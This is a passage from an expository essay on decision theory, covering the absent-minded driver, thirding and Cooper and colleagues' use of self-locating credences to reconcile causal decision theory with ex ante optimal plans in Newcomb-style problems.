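That pairing rests mathematically on a result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved about a forgetful driver. Before setting off, he plans his journey home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. At an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

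If he always drives on, he gets 1, and if he always exits, he gets 0. His best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives him 4/3 on average. But will he still want to follow this plan when he reaches an exit?

He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. Exiting is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 if this is the first exit, since he will exit at the next one with probability 1/3, and 1 if it is the second. Its expected value is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. With halving, his credence in the first exit would be 2/3, driving on would seem better to him, and he would abandon the plan.

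Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds generally. Suppose someone may face the same choice more than once without knowing it. Given thirding, no act then looks better to them than the ones prescribed by the plan that was best in advance. A real agent and her exact simulation are like the driver at his two exits, so the result also applies to predictors who run exact simulations.

Whether the driver keeps his original plan depends on what he assumes about his choice at the other exit. In the calculation above, he assumed that he would follow the plan there whatever he did at this exit. If he instead assumes that he will use the same rule at any later exit as he uses now, the only plan he won't want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 instead of 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions appealing and think that neither is right in every case.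 Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox, arguing that planning and acting involve different considerations that don't conflict.

### Predictions that aren't exact copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to predictors and other people who only resemble the agent. In their main example, the police have caught twins, Dorothea and Theodora, robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora faces her choice twice, with a drug making her forget the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if they both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does.

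Theodora thinks much as her sister does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is how Theodora would behave if she simulated Dorothea three times on each waking, then had a 5/6 chance of doing what most of the simulations did and a 1/6 chance of doing the opposite. Dorothea can therefore treat her sister as running six simulations of her in all. If Dorothea is a thirder, her credence that she is one of them is 6/7.

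Only certain polynomials can be rewritten as simulations in this way. For other formulas, Cooper and colleagues use simulations that come closer and closer to the true behaviour, or simulations that match only how that behaviour would respond to a small change in the agent's plan. Their final method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. The agent divides her credence among the places where something depends on her plan, and gives more to those where the dependence is stronger.

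Their main theorem is that if everything that depends on her plan varies smoothly with it (is differentiable), then with these beliefs CDT permits every plan that is best ex ante. They also show that CDT permits exactly those plans from which no slight shift towards any act raises ex ante value, to a first approximation.

### Permitted but not required

A plan is permitted in this sense, or "ratifiable", if an agent who expects to follow it finds no act better than the ones it prescribes. More than one plan can pass this test, and some of them may be bad. Dorothea has three permitted plans:

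| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

Under CDT with the new beliefs, any of the three plans is acceptable to Dorothea once she expects to follow it, although the third is the best available to her and the second is the worst. The worst plan is acceptable because a smooth curve is level at its lowest point as well as at its highest, so if she expects to follow that plan, she is indifferent between her two acts. An ex ante rule tells her to cooperate with probability 0.88. She could choose the plan with the highest ex ante value from those CDT permits, but then she would be using an ex ante rule.

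This gap doesn't affect Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and the coin-tossing predictor. There, a plan's value rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, so always one-boxing is the only plan that passes.

### Predictions that jump

Smoothness matters because some predictors respond to the slightest change. Suppose an agent has a bottle of wine. Yesterday a demon worked out whether there was any chance that she would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking 0, and drinking poison −100, so the best plan is never to drink.

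If she expects to follow this plan, she is sure that the wine is good. She would then rather drink it if she is the real person, and is indifferent if she is part of the demon's prediction, because she expects the real person to leave the wine alone. Overall, drinking looks better, so CDT doesn't permit the best plan. Cooper and colleagues prove that no adjustment to her self-locating beliefs can fix this if those beliefs meet two conditions. She must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and think her choice affects what that copy does. She must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

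This problem does not arise with a less sensitive demon. If he ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only when the simulated person drank, the best plan would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT with thirding would permit that plan.

The theorem also requires the copies to randomise independently. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulated person doesn't take. If the simulated person takes neither, he puts the money in a random box. When she and the simulated person toss separate coins, she can choose a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. When their coins always land the same way, any box she pays for is empty, so the best plan is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, each box is worth $1.50 on average and costs $1, so a causal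 reasoner buys one.

### Predictors who don't simulate anyone

The argument is easiest to accept when the predictor runs a simulation that feels like the agent's own life. It is harder to accept when Sobel's psychologist only studied the agent's childhood, or when the predictor in the DNA case only read her genes. One possible answer, from a reader in Demski's discussion of MacAskill's essay, is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. That might apply to a near-perfect predictor, but it is hard to believe that a predictor who is right 51 per cent of the time has a conscious model of the agent.

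Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps only behaviour should determine what counts as a copy of her, and a prediction that always matches her choice behaves as she does. This can require her to disregard what she sees. In one of their cases, twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If each twin thinks she could only be someone who sees what she sees, she knows which twin she is and defects. CDT permits her to cooperate only if she gives some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see that her own shoes are not that twin's colour.

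The size of these credences is also partly arbitrary. One could equally describe Theodora as running four simulations on each waking and ignoring the first, which would change Dorothea's credence that she is simulated from 6/7 to 8/9 without affecting which plans CDT permits. This makes the number look more like part of a calculation than an estimate of where she is. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. Beliefs chosen for that purpose show that CDT and ex ante rules can be reconciled, but they give a causal theorist no independent reason to one-box.

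The method also seems to apply beyond predictions. If the choice of the son in Nozick's example is evidence about his genes, the same formula would give him some credence in being the gene, and he might then choose baseball to make himself healthy. A defender has to explain why someone may identify with a psychologist's forecast but not with a gene.

### Caring only about oneself

Even a perfect simulation isn't enough to make an agent take just one box if she cares only about what happens to herself. Like the selfish person who takes Right in Bomb, she has nothing to gain or lose if she is simulated, so she takes both boxes, no matter how confident she is that she is in a simulation.

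Cooper and colleagues exclude such agents by attaching utility to the final outcome, so that every copy wants the same thing. According to a reader in Demski's discussion, updateless decision theory does this too. An agent who follows it values whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me", so she has to be altruistic towards her copies. The reader thought this was a problem for people, who plausibly have such selfish desires, but not for designing artificial agents, which don't need them.

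Someone replied that a selfish person facing Bomb would still have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. The first reader agreed, but answered that since she had made no such commitment, taking Right was rational. So doubting where one is hasn't avoided the earlier dispute about binding.

### When the agent can see the million

Even when the boxes are transparent, the agent can doubt whether she is real, because a simulated person can see a million too. In the conditional version, suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box and fills the real box if the simulated person takes it alone. If she expects to one-box, thirding gives her an even chance of being simulated. If she is simulated, one-boxing gets the real person $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 beside an empty box, a gain of $999,000. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing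 is therefore $499,000 better on average.

If she instead expects to take both boxes, she should be certain that she is simulated, because no real person with that plan finds the million. She then has every reason to one-box, so two-boxing isn't permitted. If she sees an empty box, she knows that she is real, since the predictor simulates nobody in that position, and she takes the thousand. The result is (one, two), the best ex ante plan.

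In the unconditional version, the predictor simulates her in front of a full box and in front of an empty one, and fills the real box only if she takes one box both times. CDT now permits one-boxing in both cases, worth $1,000,000, but also two-boxing in both, worth $1,000. Someone who expects to two-box whatever she sees thinks that one-boxing in either simulation would not fill the real box, because the other simulated person will two-box. Dai's first updateless algorithm could also get stuck on two-boxing in both cases.

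The same doubt can lead a causal reasoner to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates her being told that it landed tails. When she hears "tails", she has an even chance of being in that simulation, where paying is worth $10,000. The expected value of paying is then 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, the same as that of the plan to pay before the toss.

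Cooper and colleagues assume a single observation in their main text, but an appendix extends the theorem to agents who may observe different things. The agent applies the method separately to each observation while holding the rest of her plan fixed. Under the same smoothness condition, CDT still permits every plan that is best ex ante. The extended theorem covers the transparent boxes, though the appendix doesn't work through that case.

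As in Bomb, an agent who may be simulated isn't refusing a sure gain when she leaves the thousand behind. This defence fails if she can find out that she is real. Suppose the predictor forecasts, without simulating anyone, what she would do after seeing the million and learning for certain that she is not a simulation. The best ex ante plan is still to leave the thousand, but a causal reasoner who accepts that she is not a simulation will take the thousand, unless she is willing to think that she might be the forecast itself.
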